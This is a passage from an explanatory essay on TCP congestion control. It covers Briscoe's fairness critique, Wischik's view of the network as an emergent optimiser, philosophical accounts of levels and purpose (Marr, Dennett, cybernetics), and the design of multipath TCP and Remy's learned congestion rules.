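Bob Briscoe, a researcher at the British telecommunications company BT and University College London, made a broader attack in *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), arguing that engineers who compare flow rates are sharing out the wrong thing among the wrong recipients.

Briscoe argued that rates are the wrong thing to compare because they measure neither benefit nor cost. The benefit of a given rate is private to each user, and the value of a bit might differ by ten orders of magnitude between a text message and a video. In *Freedom with Accountability for Causing Congestion in a Connectionless Internetwork* (2009), Briscoe attributes this figure to market studies that he could not cite. The figure is therefore hard to check, but his argument only requires the differences to be large.

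How much a user's traffic harms other users depends on congestion as well as the user's sending rate. Briscoe measures this harm by the amount of the user's data that the network drops, which he calls congestion volume. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second for half a second into a line that carries 450 kilobits per second, the line drops 10% of the traffic, so the users cause 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion volume. The same rates on an uncongested line would not harm other users.

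Flows are the wrong recipients of capacity because a person can open as many as they like. Suppose Ann and Ben share a link of 1,000 packets per second, all RTTs are equal, and Ann opens one connection while Ben opens nine. Reno gives each connection 100 packets per second, so Ben gets 900. The same split follows from the purpose-level description, where the imbalance looks larger. If Ben's total rate is y, each of his connections has a rate of y/9 and a utility of −1,800/y, so together they contribute −16,200/y. That is the utility of a single Reno flow with 81 times Ann's weight, a weight Ben gave himself by opening more connections.

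Users can also gain by keeping their flows running longer. Briscoe imagines a refugee camp where each loaf of bread is divided equally among the people in the queue. Someone who is always in the queue while others come and go ends up with far more bread than they do. TCP likewise divides a link equally among the flows present at each moment, regardless of how much their users have already received.

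Briscoe accepted Kelly's theory and used it to criticize TCP. He describes TCP as, loosely, Kelly's 1997 scheme with every flow's weight set to one instead of chosen by the users who pay. Equal weights are very unlikely to match what people value. In practice the match is even worse, because programs that transfer large files often gain extra weight by opening several connections, although such transfers usually lose the least from waiting. He proposed that networks should be able to hold users accountable for their congestion volume, for example through a monthly allowance within a flat fee.

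### The replies

The main published response was Floyd and Allman's *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (2008), although they say it is not a rebuttal. They defend roughly equal flow rates as an acceptable goal, without claiming it is the best. They argue that it requires little of routers and no new contracts between network companies, and that it gives everyone a reasonable chance of some capacity. It had also worked for twenty years without frequent reports of collapse or intolerable unfairness.

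They also doubt that most people involved with the Internet would accept Briscoe's alternative, because maximising total utility favours people with more money if utility is measured by willingness to pay. Briscoe had anticipated part of this objection, and wanted universities or whole countries to be able to buy capacity together and share it among their members under their own rules.

Floyd and Allman largely concede the point about users with many connections. They acknowledge that equal flow rates are hard to enforce and that engineers disagree about what should count as one flow. The existing limits were piecemeal. The web's standard at the time advised browsers to keep no more than two persistent connections to any server, and some operating systems capped the number of peer-to-peer connections at five or ten.

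Others disputed the economics or the history. In *why fair sharing?*, a mailing-list message, Antonov (2007) agreed with most of Briscoe's paper but objected to its focus on costs, arguing that Internet providers maximise profit and so favour their most profitable customers. Another message in the thread replied that competition forces providers to satisfy users, and that Kelly's work already covers this. Cieslak (2008), in *Does TCP Need an Overhaul?*, wrote to a list for network operators that fairness was probably never a design goal of TCP. This agrees with Jacobson's 1988 statement that endpoint algorithms could not ensure fair sharing, and it weakens the charge that TCP failed at its own task, although Ann still gets a tenth of the link.

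## 2005 to 2010: the three descriptions are named, and why they can all be true

While engineers argued over what TCP was meant to do, Damon Wischik, then at University College London (UCL), was giving talks about a purpose that nobody had intended. The first was a seminar on 25 May 2005. Its abstract, UCL's *Network teleology* (teleology is the study of ends or purposes), presents TCP as in effect a distributed algorithm that solves an optimisation problem. The abstract's practical reason for taking this view is that it prompts people to ask how the solution changes when capacity changes, and whether this is the problem they want the network to solve. Wischik's *Talks etc* lists two later talks on the same theme, at a Cambridge school on 24 September 2009 and at a UCL conference on 10 December 2010.

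The slides show a page of a sender's code, which Wischik labels "microscopic rules of behaviour", and a graph of one flow's rate over eight seconds. From these rules, theorists derive "macroscopic formulae" for the average behaviour of one component, and then "teleological descriptions" of how the whole behaves. These are the algorithm, mechanism and purpose levels. He calls the last "emergent teleology" because the network as a whole behaves as if it were trying to solve a problem that no part of it is working on. In the abstract, Wischik calls this behaviour a scientific discovery and not a design goal, since it was found more than a decade after the key algorithms were in place.

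The claims in the talks are slightly stronger than the theorem supports. Wischik describes the maximised sum as the total of every user's happiness, and according to the abstract, the Internet shares capacity "as fairly as possible". But the utilities are derived from the senders' throughput formula, not from how happy users are, and whether the split is fair depends on which definition of fairness on Mo and Walrand's scale one prefers.

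Kelly had noticed the lifelike quality of networks earlier. In *Modelling communication networks*, a Royal Society lecture of the mid-1990s, he said that large networks often appear as "coherent, almost intelligent, organisms". He was speaking mainly of telephone networks, where engineers had designed simple local rules to find nearly the best routes. The lecture also describes how this coherence can break down. If a blocked call takes a detour over two links, it uses two circuits instead of one, which blocks more calls and causes more detours. At certain loads, such a network can settle into either of two states, one with few blocked calls and one with many.

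### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

The best-known scheme of levels comes from research on vision. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) explains it with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't matter, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that a refund cancels a purchase. These conditions define addition. The second level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The third is the hardware, which can differ even when the steps are the same, as when a child adds with a pencil.

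The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more interested in prediction. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer. A player who takes the "physical stance" predicts the computer's moves from the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice but useful if the machine is unplugged. A player who takes the "design stance" works through the program and assumes that each part does its job. A player who takes the "intentional stance" assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and expects it to make the best move.

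| Subject | Wischik | Marr | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the network divides its capacity | Teleological description | Closest to the top level | Closest to the intentional stance |
| One sender's average rate | Macroscopic formula | No counterpart | Design stance, with the sender as one part |
| The sender's code | Microscopic rules | Algorithm | Design stance, with the steps as parts |
| Chips and cables | Not covered | Hardware | Physical stance |

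Marr's middle level is the algorithm itself, step by step, while Wischik's is an average over many steps. The closest thing to Wischik's level in Marr's chapter is a remark about gas in a bottle. Physicists relate the gas's temperature to its pressure without writing an equation for each particle, and then try to show that this description is consistent with a description of the particles. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* sets out an earlier version of Marr's scheme, with a fourth level called "mechanisms" between algorithm and hardware. That level describes the machinery that carries out an algorithm, not an average over its steps.

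Another difference is that Marr's three levels all describe the same device, whereas TCP's code and formula describe one sender and its purpose describes the whole network, so no sender performs the top-level task. Marr also wanted the top level to show why a computation is the right one, as the shoppers' expectations do for addition. Nothing comparable shows why Reno's utility function is the right one. A utility function that rises with the sending rate, with diminishing returns, could give flow 0 in the running example 333, 414 or nearly 500 packets per second, depending on its exact form.

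Marr thought it best to start at the top level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. TCP's history is only a partial counterexample. Engineers wrote, tested and repaired Reno without knowing what it maximised, but they couldn't derive the rates of a large network from its code.

The intentional stance resembles the purpose level because both predict behaviour by working out the best option within some constraints. But someone playing chess against a computer also has to consider what the computer knows. The planner's calculation for TCP doesn't ascribe knowledge to anyone, and no computer in the network knows all the rates. Dennett expects a good outcome because of skilled programmers or, for living things, natural selection. For TCP, that expectation rests on a theorem, and an engineer can use its assumptions about senders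 and links to tell when to expect the prediction to fail.

### Purpose as feedback

A much older paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), defines purpose without referring to beliefs, plans or designers. It calls behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the gap between the present state and the goal drives the correction. A torpedo that steers towards its target fits this definition, but a clock does not, because it does not move towards a final state, even though someone designed it for a purpose. The paper adds that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism and does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the definition to wartime work on a device for anti-aircraft guns, meant to predict where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

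A network of Reno flows is the opposite of the clock. No one designed it to maximise total utility, but feedback moves it towards the maximum by closing the gap between the slope of each flow's utility curve and the loss rate on its path. The network fits the definition imperfectly, because no signal in it measures total utility and each sender corrects only its own gap.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe how such behaviour goes wrong. A machine that overshoots a moving target gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again and swings more and more widely. They compare the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings in the same way when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth. TCP's rates can oscillate around the optimum for a similar reason when loss signals arrive too late.

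By this definition, a system can reach an optimum without having a purpose. In Kelly's electrical example, currents take the pattern that loses the least energy as heat. Suppose 4 amps split between two resistors in parallel, one of 1 ohm and one of 3 ohms. The voltage across both is the same, so by Ohm's law the currents are 3 amps and 1 amp. They produce 3² × 1 + 1² × 3 = 12 watts of heat. Any other split would produce more. An even split, for example, would produce 2² × 1 + 2² × 3 = 16 watts.

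The mathematics is close to TCP's. A little more current through either resistor adds heat at a rate of twice the voltage, so when the resistors carry 3 amps and 1 amp, moving a little current from one to the other would not reduce the total heat. The voltage is a local quantity equal to half of a Lagrange multiplier, much as a link's loss rate is a price. But Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve purpose for active behaviour, and they would class the resistors as passive because all their energy comes from outside. TCP senders supply their own packets and adjust how many they send in response to a signal.

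### Why the three descriptions do not compete

Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, use a bushfire to distinguish rival explanations from compatible ones. Lightning and a discarded match are rival explanations because it is very unlikely that both started the same fire. Lightning and climate change are compatible because one explains the fire at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate.

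The same is true of an event in the running example. When an operator doubles the capacity of link b, flow 1 slows from 586 to 514 packets per second. One explanation is that its sender now halves the window more often. Another is that the loss rate on link a has risen from 0.058% to 0.076%, and the formula gives 514 at that loss rate. A third is that 514 is flow 1's rate in the best split of the new capacities. All three can be correct. A rival explanation, by contrast, would be that the receiving computer had become too slow to accept more packets.

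The descriptions agree because each follows from the one below it, given certain assumptions. To get from the code to the formula, a modeller assumes a long flow with steady losses, few timeouts and an RTT that doesn't depend on the flow's own window. The formula leaves out the exact times of the packets. Different code can lead to the same formula, such as the code for the sender that adds a quarter of a packet per round trip and cuts its window by an eighth.

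To get from the formula to the maximum, a theorist assumes that all flows respond to the same signal, that each link drops the same fraction of every flow's packets, and that links drop packets only when they are full. This time the formula's constant doesn't affect the flows' rates, because changing it multiplies every flow's utility by the same factor, which doesn't move the maximum. The running example settles at 414 and 586 packets per second with either √2 or the sawtooth's √(3/2), but the loss rate on each link is 0.058% with √2 and 0.044% with √(3/2).

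While these assumptions hold, the purpose-level description follows from the code, so the two can't contradict each other. If the assumptions fail, the purpose-level description may be false. For example, when all three flows halve their windows together, the code still describes each sender correctly, but the planner's solution gives the wrong rates.

Physics has a well-studied case of the same relation. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a small sealed box of fluid. An atom-by-atom description needs about six trillion trillion numbers for the positions and velocities. A fluid description needs only the density, pressure and temperature across the box and a few properties such as viscosity. Physicists can derive the equations for the fluid from those for the atoms, and in many cases the fluid properties they have calculated this way match measurements.

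In TCP, lost packets and lines of code are enough to produce every change in a window. The maximum is the point at which those changes cancel out. It is not a further force on the rates, just as the least possible heat is not a force on electrons. This answers a worry raised by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that a high-level cause seems redundant if low-level causes are enough to produce an effect.

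Some philosophers would still call the utility function a cause. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that anyone who finds a pattern that predicts what will happen when something is varied has found a causal power. His example is a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign, which would draw larger crowds in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does. Similarly, if every sender switched from Reno's utility to the logarithm, flow 0 would fall from 414 packets per second to 333, whichever code produced the change. People can agree about both numbers even if they disagree about whether "cause" covers only physical pushes or anything that makes a difference.

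### Can anything be said to maximise something?

A critic might say that the purpose level is empty. For any outcome, even a stone lying on the ground, one can define a quantity that is 1 for that outcome and 0 for every other, and then say that the system has maximised it.

The trick also works with plausible utilities. Suppose someone who doesn't know the throughput formula sees the rates of 414 and 586 in the running example and assumes that each flow's utility is the logarithm of its rate, with flow 0 weighted 1.41 times as much as the others. The sum of these utilities has its maximum at exactly the observed rates. So one set of rates can't show that Reno's utility, −200/x, is the right one.

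Other networks can. The table compares what the two sums give when only the links change. In the last row, flow 0 crosses three links of 1,000 packets per second and shares each with one other flow.

| Network | Flow 0 with weighted logarithms | Flow 0 with −200/x | Flow 0 by the throughput formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original links | 414 | 414 | 414 |
| Link b doubled | 516 | 486 | 486 |
| Three links in a row | 320 | 366 | 366 |

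The critic could choose new weights for each network, but would have to know the rates first. Reno's utility stays the same across networks, and a theorist can write it down knowing only each flow's RTT. The Santa Fe Institute reports a related 2021 argument by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. By that measure, one curve for all networks does much better than a new set of weights for each.

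The claim is also not empty, because it can be false. It fails in the three-link network that mixes Reno and FAST, where the critic can still fit weights after the fact, but doing so predicts nothing. Even when every flow uses Reno, the predictions are less accurate if there are only a few flows, as in Mo and Walrand's simulation.

The critic is therefore right that the word "maximise" establishes very little on its own. Whether a stone maximises anything is a dispute about how to use the word. But an experiment can test whether one set of utilities, fixed in advance, gives the right rates for the next network.

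### Does a goal have to be represented or selected?

Another critic might accept the prediction but deny that it has anything to do with purpose. A person who wants coffee has some representation of coffee. A heart has no representation of its purpose, but it exists because earlier hearts pumped blood. The sum of utilities doesn't seem to be a purpose in either sense, since it appears nowhere in the code and played no part in the choice of the code.

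One family of theories defines a part's function historically, as the effect that explains why the part is there. On these theories, the heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise doesn't explain why hearts exist. By this standard, the function of halving the window is to prevent congestion collapse. Jacobson introduced it for that reason, and Floyd and Allman later defended TCP on its record of avoiding collapse and intolerable unfairness. Neither reason involves the sum of −1/x, which looks more like a side effect, as the heart's noise is.

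Under other theories, a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do, regardless of the part's history. Halving the window helps the network settle at particular rates, so under these theories that is one of its functions, and the purpose level is easy to justify. But halving the window also contributes to other things an analyst might choose to explain, such as the sawtooth shape of a graph, so many other effects would count as functions too.

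Dennett takes a position between the two. He describes regularities that a system follows without consulting any rule, as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. He expects such regularities where selection has favoured good design. TCP is an awkward case for him because it follows such a regularity but was not shaped by selection.

Some AI researchers defend the requirement that a goal be represented. One proposed definition counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. TCP fails this test, and so does a bottle cap, although the cap keeps water in the bottle very well. Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation.

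Demski calls the first kind selection and the second control. A selection process generates a candidate, gets a score for it and tries another, and only the final choice matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows one path and can't undo the effects of its adjustments. It may not represent the quantity it increases, so an observer may have to infer that quantity. Demski's examples range from thermostats, most of which store a target temperature, to plants, which achieve complicated things with no apparent stored target.

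TCP is a controller. A sender can't try a window of 60 without sending 60 packets, so the trial can cause real packet loss. A theorist, however, can treat the same network as a selection problem. The planner in the running example compares the totals for different rates and picks the largest, without sending anything. Demski reaches a similar view about other systems, and suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object.

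He also warns that one can measure a controller against many different utilities, with no single correct one. The choice is narrower for TCP. Once a theorist treats the loss rate as the price, the throughput formula fixes the slope of each flow's utility curve, leaving only its units and starting point to choose. Theorists have some freedom in choosing the price, which is why Kelly's curve differs slightly from Kunniyur and Srikant's.

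Whether all this adds up to a "purpose" depends on the definition. It does under the feedback definition of 1943 but not under the historical theories of function, and no measurement on a network could settle the matter. Measurements can, however, show whether a system behaves like one that represents its goal. A central controller that stored the sum of utilities and compared possible rates would represent its goal. If radio interference destroyed some packets of a flow that had a link to itself, the controller could detect that the link had room and raise the flow's rate, whereas Reno would slow down. If a mixed network settled at the worse of two equilibria, the controller could move it to the better one, whereas the senders cannot detect that the other exists.

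Someone could also give a controller of this kind a new goal by editing its stored formula. To change what a network of Reno flows maximises, engineers have to change the window-adjustment rule on every sender. It is wrong to infer from the purpose-level description that the network will find other ways to maximise its total when the usual ones fail, and this mistake matters more than the choice of word.

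### Is only the code real?

The last objection is that the code and the packets are all there is, and the rest is a convenient way of talking. Dennett proposed a test for such cases, by which a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list. He illustrated it with six pictures of 900 dots each, printed by a program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones and then added random errors. If the errors are few, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes less space than listing all 900 dots. In the picture with the most errors, stating the rule saves nothing.

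In an hour, the running example's network delivers about 5.7 million packets. Two capacities, three RTTs and one utility curve are enough to calculate the three average rates. These rates give the number of packets each flow delivers, but not when each packet arrives. Dennett allows for this loss of detail. Sometimes people want every exception, sometimes they want only the amount of noise, and sometimes they ignore the noise. Kelly describes the amount of noise when he estimates that, on a link with many flows, the standard deviation of a Reno flow's rate is about 35% of its average.

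Two people can also both do well using different patterns. In Dennett's example, one bets on a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors, while the other bets on a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Similarly, a network engineer who simulates every packet will be wrong less often than one who solves the planner's problem, but may need hours of computing instead of a line of algebra. Dennett accepts, however, that lower-level predictions beat higher-level ones when they conflict, though they take more computation.

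The pattern need not have an orderly process behind it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells in which each cell switches on or off according to the state of its eight neighbours. Shapes called gliders travel across the grid, although no cell moves. Dennett describes an arrangement of about ten trillion cells that could play chess. An observer who understood what it was could predict its future from the rules of chess, without calculating the state of any cell. Dennett writes that this kind of order can arise "as if by a hidden hand" from many small events. The equilibrium rates of a TCP network arise in the same way, from many separate halvings.

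McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that neither compression nor prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set is the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder called noise. Whether a pattern compresses the data depends partly on that noise, which may have different causes from the pattern. One could therefore keep the cause of a pattern unchanged, alter everything else, and make a bogus pattern compress the data better. Prediction also fails as a test, he argues, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them, with more noise, and any limit on acceptable noise is arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern in data is real, all of them are.

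McAllister's argument applies to TCP if the only evidence is a record of packets. Heavy interference could hide the square-root relation in that record even though the senders' code stayed the same. But McAllister asks how to decide which patterns reflect the world's structure without appealing to any prior knowledge of that structure. Engineers have such knowledge of TCP, because people wrote the code and anyone can read it. The case for the maximum rests on a derivation from that code, and the packet record can be used to check the derivation's assumptions.

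Wallace gives this kind of derivation more weight than Dennett's test does. He observes that physicists readily accept new higher-level things, such as fluids or the quanta of sound in a crystal, as long as the theory of these things is useful and can be derived or constructed from lower-level physics. The maximum that Reno flows approach meets both conditions in networks where the assumptions hold, but not in the mixed networks of the previous section.

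He also points out that someone who says there is no fluid, only atoms, must then say there are no atoms, only quantum fields, and even the best current theory of those fields is an approximation to something unknown. The same problem arises sooner for someone who says that only the code is real. The congestion window is a number stored in a computer's memory as a pattern of electric charges, and a packet is a pattern of pulses in a cable or a radio wave. Anyone who dismisses the maximum merely because it is a pattern in lower-level events has to dismiss the window and the packet as well.

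Robertson and Wilson mention philosophers who think talk of levels adds nothing useful to talk of scale and composition. One could describe TCP's three levels without the word: the code covers one sender from packet to packet, the formula covers one sender over many round trips, and the maximum covers all senders once their rates have settled. Robertson and Wilson also warn that levels differing only in detail are easy to create, since dropping a decimal place produces a new one. The throughput formula is more useful than a rounded-off version of the code because it introduces a new variable, the loss rate, which lets us answer new questions correctly.

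Dennett declined to say whether his own view was a kind of realism, because he thought the view was clearer than the label. We can likewise describe the sum of utilities without deciding whether it is real. A router's operator can measure the loss rates that serve as prices, and anyone can check whether the flows settle at the predicted rates. Nobody can measure the total utility directly, and two theorists can multiply it by different constants and still make the same predictions about every packet.

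## 2008 to 2026: designing from the purpose or from the formula

Theorists had worked from Reno's code to a formula, and from the formula to a purpose. Wischik ends his slides by reversing the order. Engineers would first decide what the network should maximise, then work out how each sender must behave on average to achieve that, and then invent the code. Under the purpose he already had in mind, the flows would still maximise a sum of utilities, but they would be limited only by the network's total capacity, not by how its links are connected.

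### One pool from many links

Ordinary TCP cannot achieve this, because each flow has a single path. Suppose a website has two 100 megabit-per-second (Mbps) Internet links, with two flows on the first and four on the second. The flows on the first get 50 Mbps each and those on the second get 25. The slides *What mathematicians should know about the Internet* then add flows that can split their packets between the links. The first such flow puts all its traffic on the less crowded link, where three flows now get 33 Mbps each. When a second joins, all eight flows get 25 Mbps, and when a third joins, all nine get 22. The last two rates are those a single 200 Mbps link would give, so one limit on total traffic has replaced the separate limits on each link.

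In *The Resource Pooling Principle*, Wischik, Handley and Bagnulo Braun call this resource pooling. Network designers had long pooled resources piecemeal, for example to balance loads or survive failures. The paper argues that senders with several paths could do it across the whole Internet.

Pooling can even help flows whose own paths don't include the spare capacity. Wischik's slides compare this to a passenger who gets a seat to Aberdeen because the train to Bristol has room. In a network, a flow on a crowded link moves some traffic to a second link, a flow there moves some to a third, and so on. Wischik, Raiciu and Handley, in *Balancing Resource Pooling and Equipoise in Multipath Transport*, give an example with four links and three flows, each of which can use two of the links. If each flow controls its two paths separately, the links lose between 0.38% and 2.67% of packets, and the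 flows get between 125 and 198 packets per second. If each flow moves its traffic to the less congested path, every link loses 0.67% of packets and every flow gets 172 packets per second.

### From the purpose to the code

Han, Srikant and colleagues in 2003 and Kelly and Voice in 2005 had already solved the maximisation problem for flows with several paths. In this version of the problem, a flow's utility depends on its total rate over all its paths. An extra packet per second adds the same utility whichever path it takes, but the penalty for congestion depends on the path. If one path loses 1% of packets and another loses 2%, the flow gains by moving traffic from the second to the first, until the loss rates are equal or it no longer uses the second path. The best split therefore uses only the least congested paths. Kelly and Voice also worked out how quickly senders can move traffic between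 paths without destabilising the network.

In *Design, implementation and evaluation of congestion control for multipath TCP*, Wischik, Raiciu and colleagues turned this result into a rule that resembles Reno. The sender keeps one window for each path. Each acknowledgement increases its path's window by one divided by the total of all the windows, and each loss reduces that path's window by half the total. The increases and decreases balance when the total is √2/√p, where p is the loss rate on the least congested path. Reno's window on a single path with that loss rate is the same size. On more congested paths, the decreases outweigh the increases and the window shrinks to zero.

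The total does not depend on the number of paths, so a flow that sends two streams through the same bottleneck takes no more than one Reno flow would. Two separate Reno windows would take twice as much. Up to this point, the engineers had followed Wischik's order, from purpose to formula to code.

### What the theory left out

The equations treat a path's loss rate as a smooth quantity, but a sender detects only individual losses. Wischik, Raiciu and Handley simulated a close variant of the coupled rule on two equally congested paths. In the equations, any split between the paths is an equilibrium, but the simulated flow almost always used only one path and switched between them at random times. When the window on path 1 is much larger, it takes several losses there to undo the effect of one loss on path 2. A chance run of losses can therefore push the flow onto one path and keep it there.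 The average over many such flows is steady, which is why the equations don't show the problem.

Flows also got stuck when conditions changed, since a sender learns about a path only from the packets it sends there. In one simulation, bursts of other traffic filled a 100 Mbps link for about 10 milliseconds each, with pauses of about 100 milliseconds between them. That left roughly 91 Mbps free on average, but the coupled flow used only 55 Mbps. Wischik, Raiciu and Handley concluded that a multipath flow "should not try too hard to pool resources".

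They therefore weakened the coupling. A loss now halves only the window of its own path, and in equilibrium each window is inversely proportional to its path's loss rate, p. If three paths lose 1%, 1% and 5% of packets, the sender keeps about 45% of its total window on each of the first two and 9% on the third. The solution to the maximisation problem would put nothing on the third path, but a sender needs some traffic there to notice when it improves. In simulations of rules ranging from full coupling to separate windows, no rule was best everywhere. The engineers chose one from the middle of the range, partly because an operating system can calculate it with simple arithmetic.

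Differences in RTT caused another problem. Suppose a phone has a WiFi path with 4% loss and an RTT of 10 milliseconds, and a 3G path with 1% loss and an RTT of 100 milliseconds. The throughput formula gives Reno 707 packets per second over WiFi and 141 over 3G. The fully coupled rule puts all traffic on 3G because that path has the lower loss rate, so it gets only 141 packets per second. Few users would install it, since their downloads would be five times slower than with Reno over WiFi.

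The engineers added two requirements. A multipath flow should get at least as much as a Reno flow would get on the best of its paths. And on any path or group of paths, it should take no more than a Reno flow would take on the best path in that group. For two paths, the final algorithm halves a path's window w at each loss there, and at each acknowledgement increases it by the smaller of

1/w

and

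max(w₁/RTT₁², w₂/RTT₂²) / (w₁/RTT₁ + w₂/RTT₂)²

With a single path, both expressions equal 1/w, which is Reno's rule. On the phone, the flow settles at 141 packets per second over 3G and 566 over WiFi, 707 in total.

The project began with a purpose, but its final design is based partly on Reno's throughput formula. Both requirements refer to that formula, not to a sum of utilities. Wischik and colleagues do not claim their algorithm is optimal, and they write that even defining optimality would take more theory than they had.

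This had an unexpected side effect. They simulated two links of 250 and 500 packets per second, each with one ordinary flow, and a multipath flow that could use both. They expected every flow to get 250 packets per second, but the ordinary flows got 130 and 315, and the multipath flow got 305. The algorithm compares the multipath flow with a Reno flow at the current loss rates, but does not account for the multipath flow's own effect on those rates.

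### Tests of multipath TCP

The engineers compared their final algorithm with the fully coupled rule and with separate Reno-like windows scaled down so that two together take one flow's share. The table shows the multipath flow's throughput in Mbps.

| Test | Separate windows | Fully coupled | Final algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with bursts of other traffic (simulated) | 85 | 55 | 83 |
| Server with two links, one with alternating light and heavy load | 47 | 54 | 61 |
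| Laptop sharing WiFi and 3G with ordinary flows | 1.66 | 1.41 | 2.21 |

On the server, separate windows did badly under heavy load because they left too much traffic on the congested link, while the coupled rule did badly under light load because it kept traffic off that link after the congestion had cleared. On the laptop, the final algorithm fell short of its first requirement, since the ordinary WiFi flow beside it got 2.56 Mbps. When the laptop had both networks to itself, multipath TCP reached 17.3 Mbps, compared with 14.4 for ordinary TCP over WiFi and 2.1 over 3G.

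In a simulated data centre, 128 computers each sent data to one other computer through 100 Mbps connections. Ordinary TCP flows, each on a randomly chosen shortest path, averaged 51 Mbps, while multipath flows with eight paths averaged 95 Mbps. In a data centre with a different layout, where the computers sent data to their neighbours, ordinary TCP averaged 297 Mbps per computer and multipath averaged 272 Mbps. The shortest paths there were also the least congested, and the multipath flows kept some traffic on longer, more congested paths.

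The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, issued the algorithm as an experimental specification, *Coupled Congestion Control for Multipath Transport Protocols* (Raiciu, Handley and Wischik, 2011). The stability theorem did little to persuade engineers to accept the algorithm. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Internet*, the same theory implied that the existing Internet was unstable, which engineers did not believe. The slides call utility maximisation a goal that "in itself is moot", but add that algorithms that can maximise any utility are flexible enough to solve any control problem.

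An IETF draft for a later algorithm, Balia, states that under certain conditions the 2011 algorithm and one of its successors either take too much from ordinary TCP flows or respond too slowly to changes. The draft describes some trade-off between the two faults as inevitable.

### Remy searches for the rules

People still devised the code for multipath TCP. In *TCP ex Machina*, Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013) used a program called Remy to do this instead. They wrote that "the so-called teleology of TCP is unknown", which was a practical problem for network designers. For example, the designers of a mobile network can hide radio losses from TCP by resending packets within the network, but this delays the packets. To decide whether the delay is worthwhile, they need to know what kind of performance TCP is meant to achieve, and the official guidance was dozens of pages of loose advice.

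The paper also cites Kelly's theorem, which the remark seems to contradict. It accepts that TCP approximately minimises total potential delay in the long run, if link speeds are fixed and congestion causes every loss. The objective, if any, was still unknown for networks where flows start and stop, link speeds vary and users care about delay. Reno's utility depends only on a flow's rate, so a mobile network's designers cannot use it to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid losing a packet.

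Remy needs a range of networks, a model of the traffic and an objective. In most of the tests, each flow's score was

log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

where throughput is the flow's average rate while it has data to send, delay is its average round-trip delay, and δ sets the importance of delay. If δ is 1, doubling the delay cancels the benefit of doubling the throughput. If δ is 0.1, a throughput gain of about 7% makes up for doubling the delay.

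Remy's senders track three numbers: the average time between acknowledgements, the average time between sending the acknowledged packets, and the latest RTT divided by the shortest so far. A table of rules assigns an action to every combination of these numbers. Each action multiplies the window by one number, adds another, and sets a minimum gap between packets. Losses don't affect the window, so random radio losses don't slow the sender down.

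The search begins with one rule for all situations. Remy draws at least 16 networks at random and simulates each for 100 seconds. It finds the rule that the senders used most, tries about 100 changes to that rule's action, and keeps the change that raises the total score most. It repeats this until no change raises the score, then moves on to the next most-used rule. After several rounds, it splits the most-used rule into eight, so that each part can have its own action, and continues the search.

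Remy applies each change to every simulated sender at the same time. If it improved one sender while holding the others fixed, and the score were throughput alone, that sender could always raise its score by sending more. Winstein and Balakrishnan point out that if every sender did this, the result would be congestion collapse.

Within a few hours, Remy produced tables of 162 to 204 rules for networks with up to 16 senders, links of 10 to 20 Mbps and RTTs of 100 to 200 milliseconds. On a simulated 15 Mbps link with eight senders, one of these tables gave 2.6 times the median throughput of NewReno, a version of Reno with better loss recovery, and cut the median queueing delay by a factor of 2.2. Compared with CUBIC, the factors were 1.7 and 3.4. The table even beat XCP, in which routers help the senders choose their rates. On a recording of a mobile network whose speed varied far outside the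 design range, it gave only 1.5 times NewReno's throughput and cut the delay by a factor of only 1.2.

For a data centre, Winstein and Balakrishnan used the score −1/throughput, which has the same form as Reno's utility. The resulting rules averaged 175 Mbps, close to the 179 Mbps of DCTCP, an algorithm made for data centres. But their average RTT was 34 milliseconds, compared with 7.5 for DCTCP. They attribute the difference to DCTCP's routers, which mark packets when a queue begins to grow. The score Remy optimised also did not reward short queues.

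Winstein and Balakrishnan could not explain clearly why the rules worked, except that they seemed to optimise the objective well. They tried and failed to write better algorithms themselves, and they describe working out each rule's purpose as difficult reverse engineering. This is the reverse of Reno, because they knew the objective from the start but did not understand the rules.

### When the design assumptions are wrong

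Remy tunes its rules to simulated networks, so the rules might fail on real ones. In a 2014 follow-up, *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues designed rules for one set of simulated networks and tested them on others.

Errors about link speed did little harm. Rules designed for links of 1 to 1,000 Mbps came within 3% of the throughput of rules designed only for 22 to 44 Mbps when both ran in that narrow range, although their queueing delay was 46% higher. Errors about the network's layout also did limited harm. In a network with the same shape as the running example, rules designed for a single bottleneck gave the long flow 17% less throughput on average than rules designed for both links, but still 7.2 times as much as CUBIC did.

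The number of senders mattered much more. Rules designed for one or two senders caused long queues or repeated losses when 100 senders used them, because each sender took up spare capacity too quickly. Rules designed for up to 100 senders took up capacity too slowly when there were only a few.

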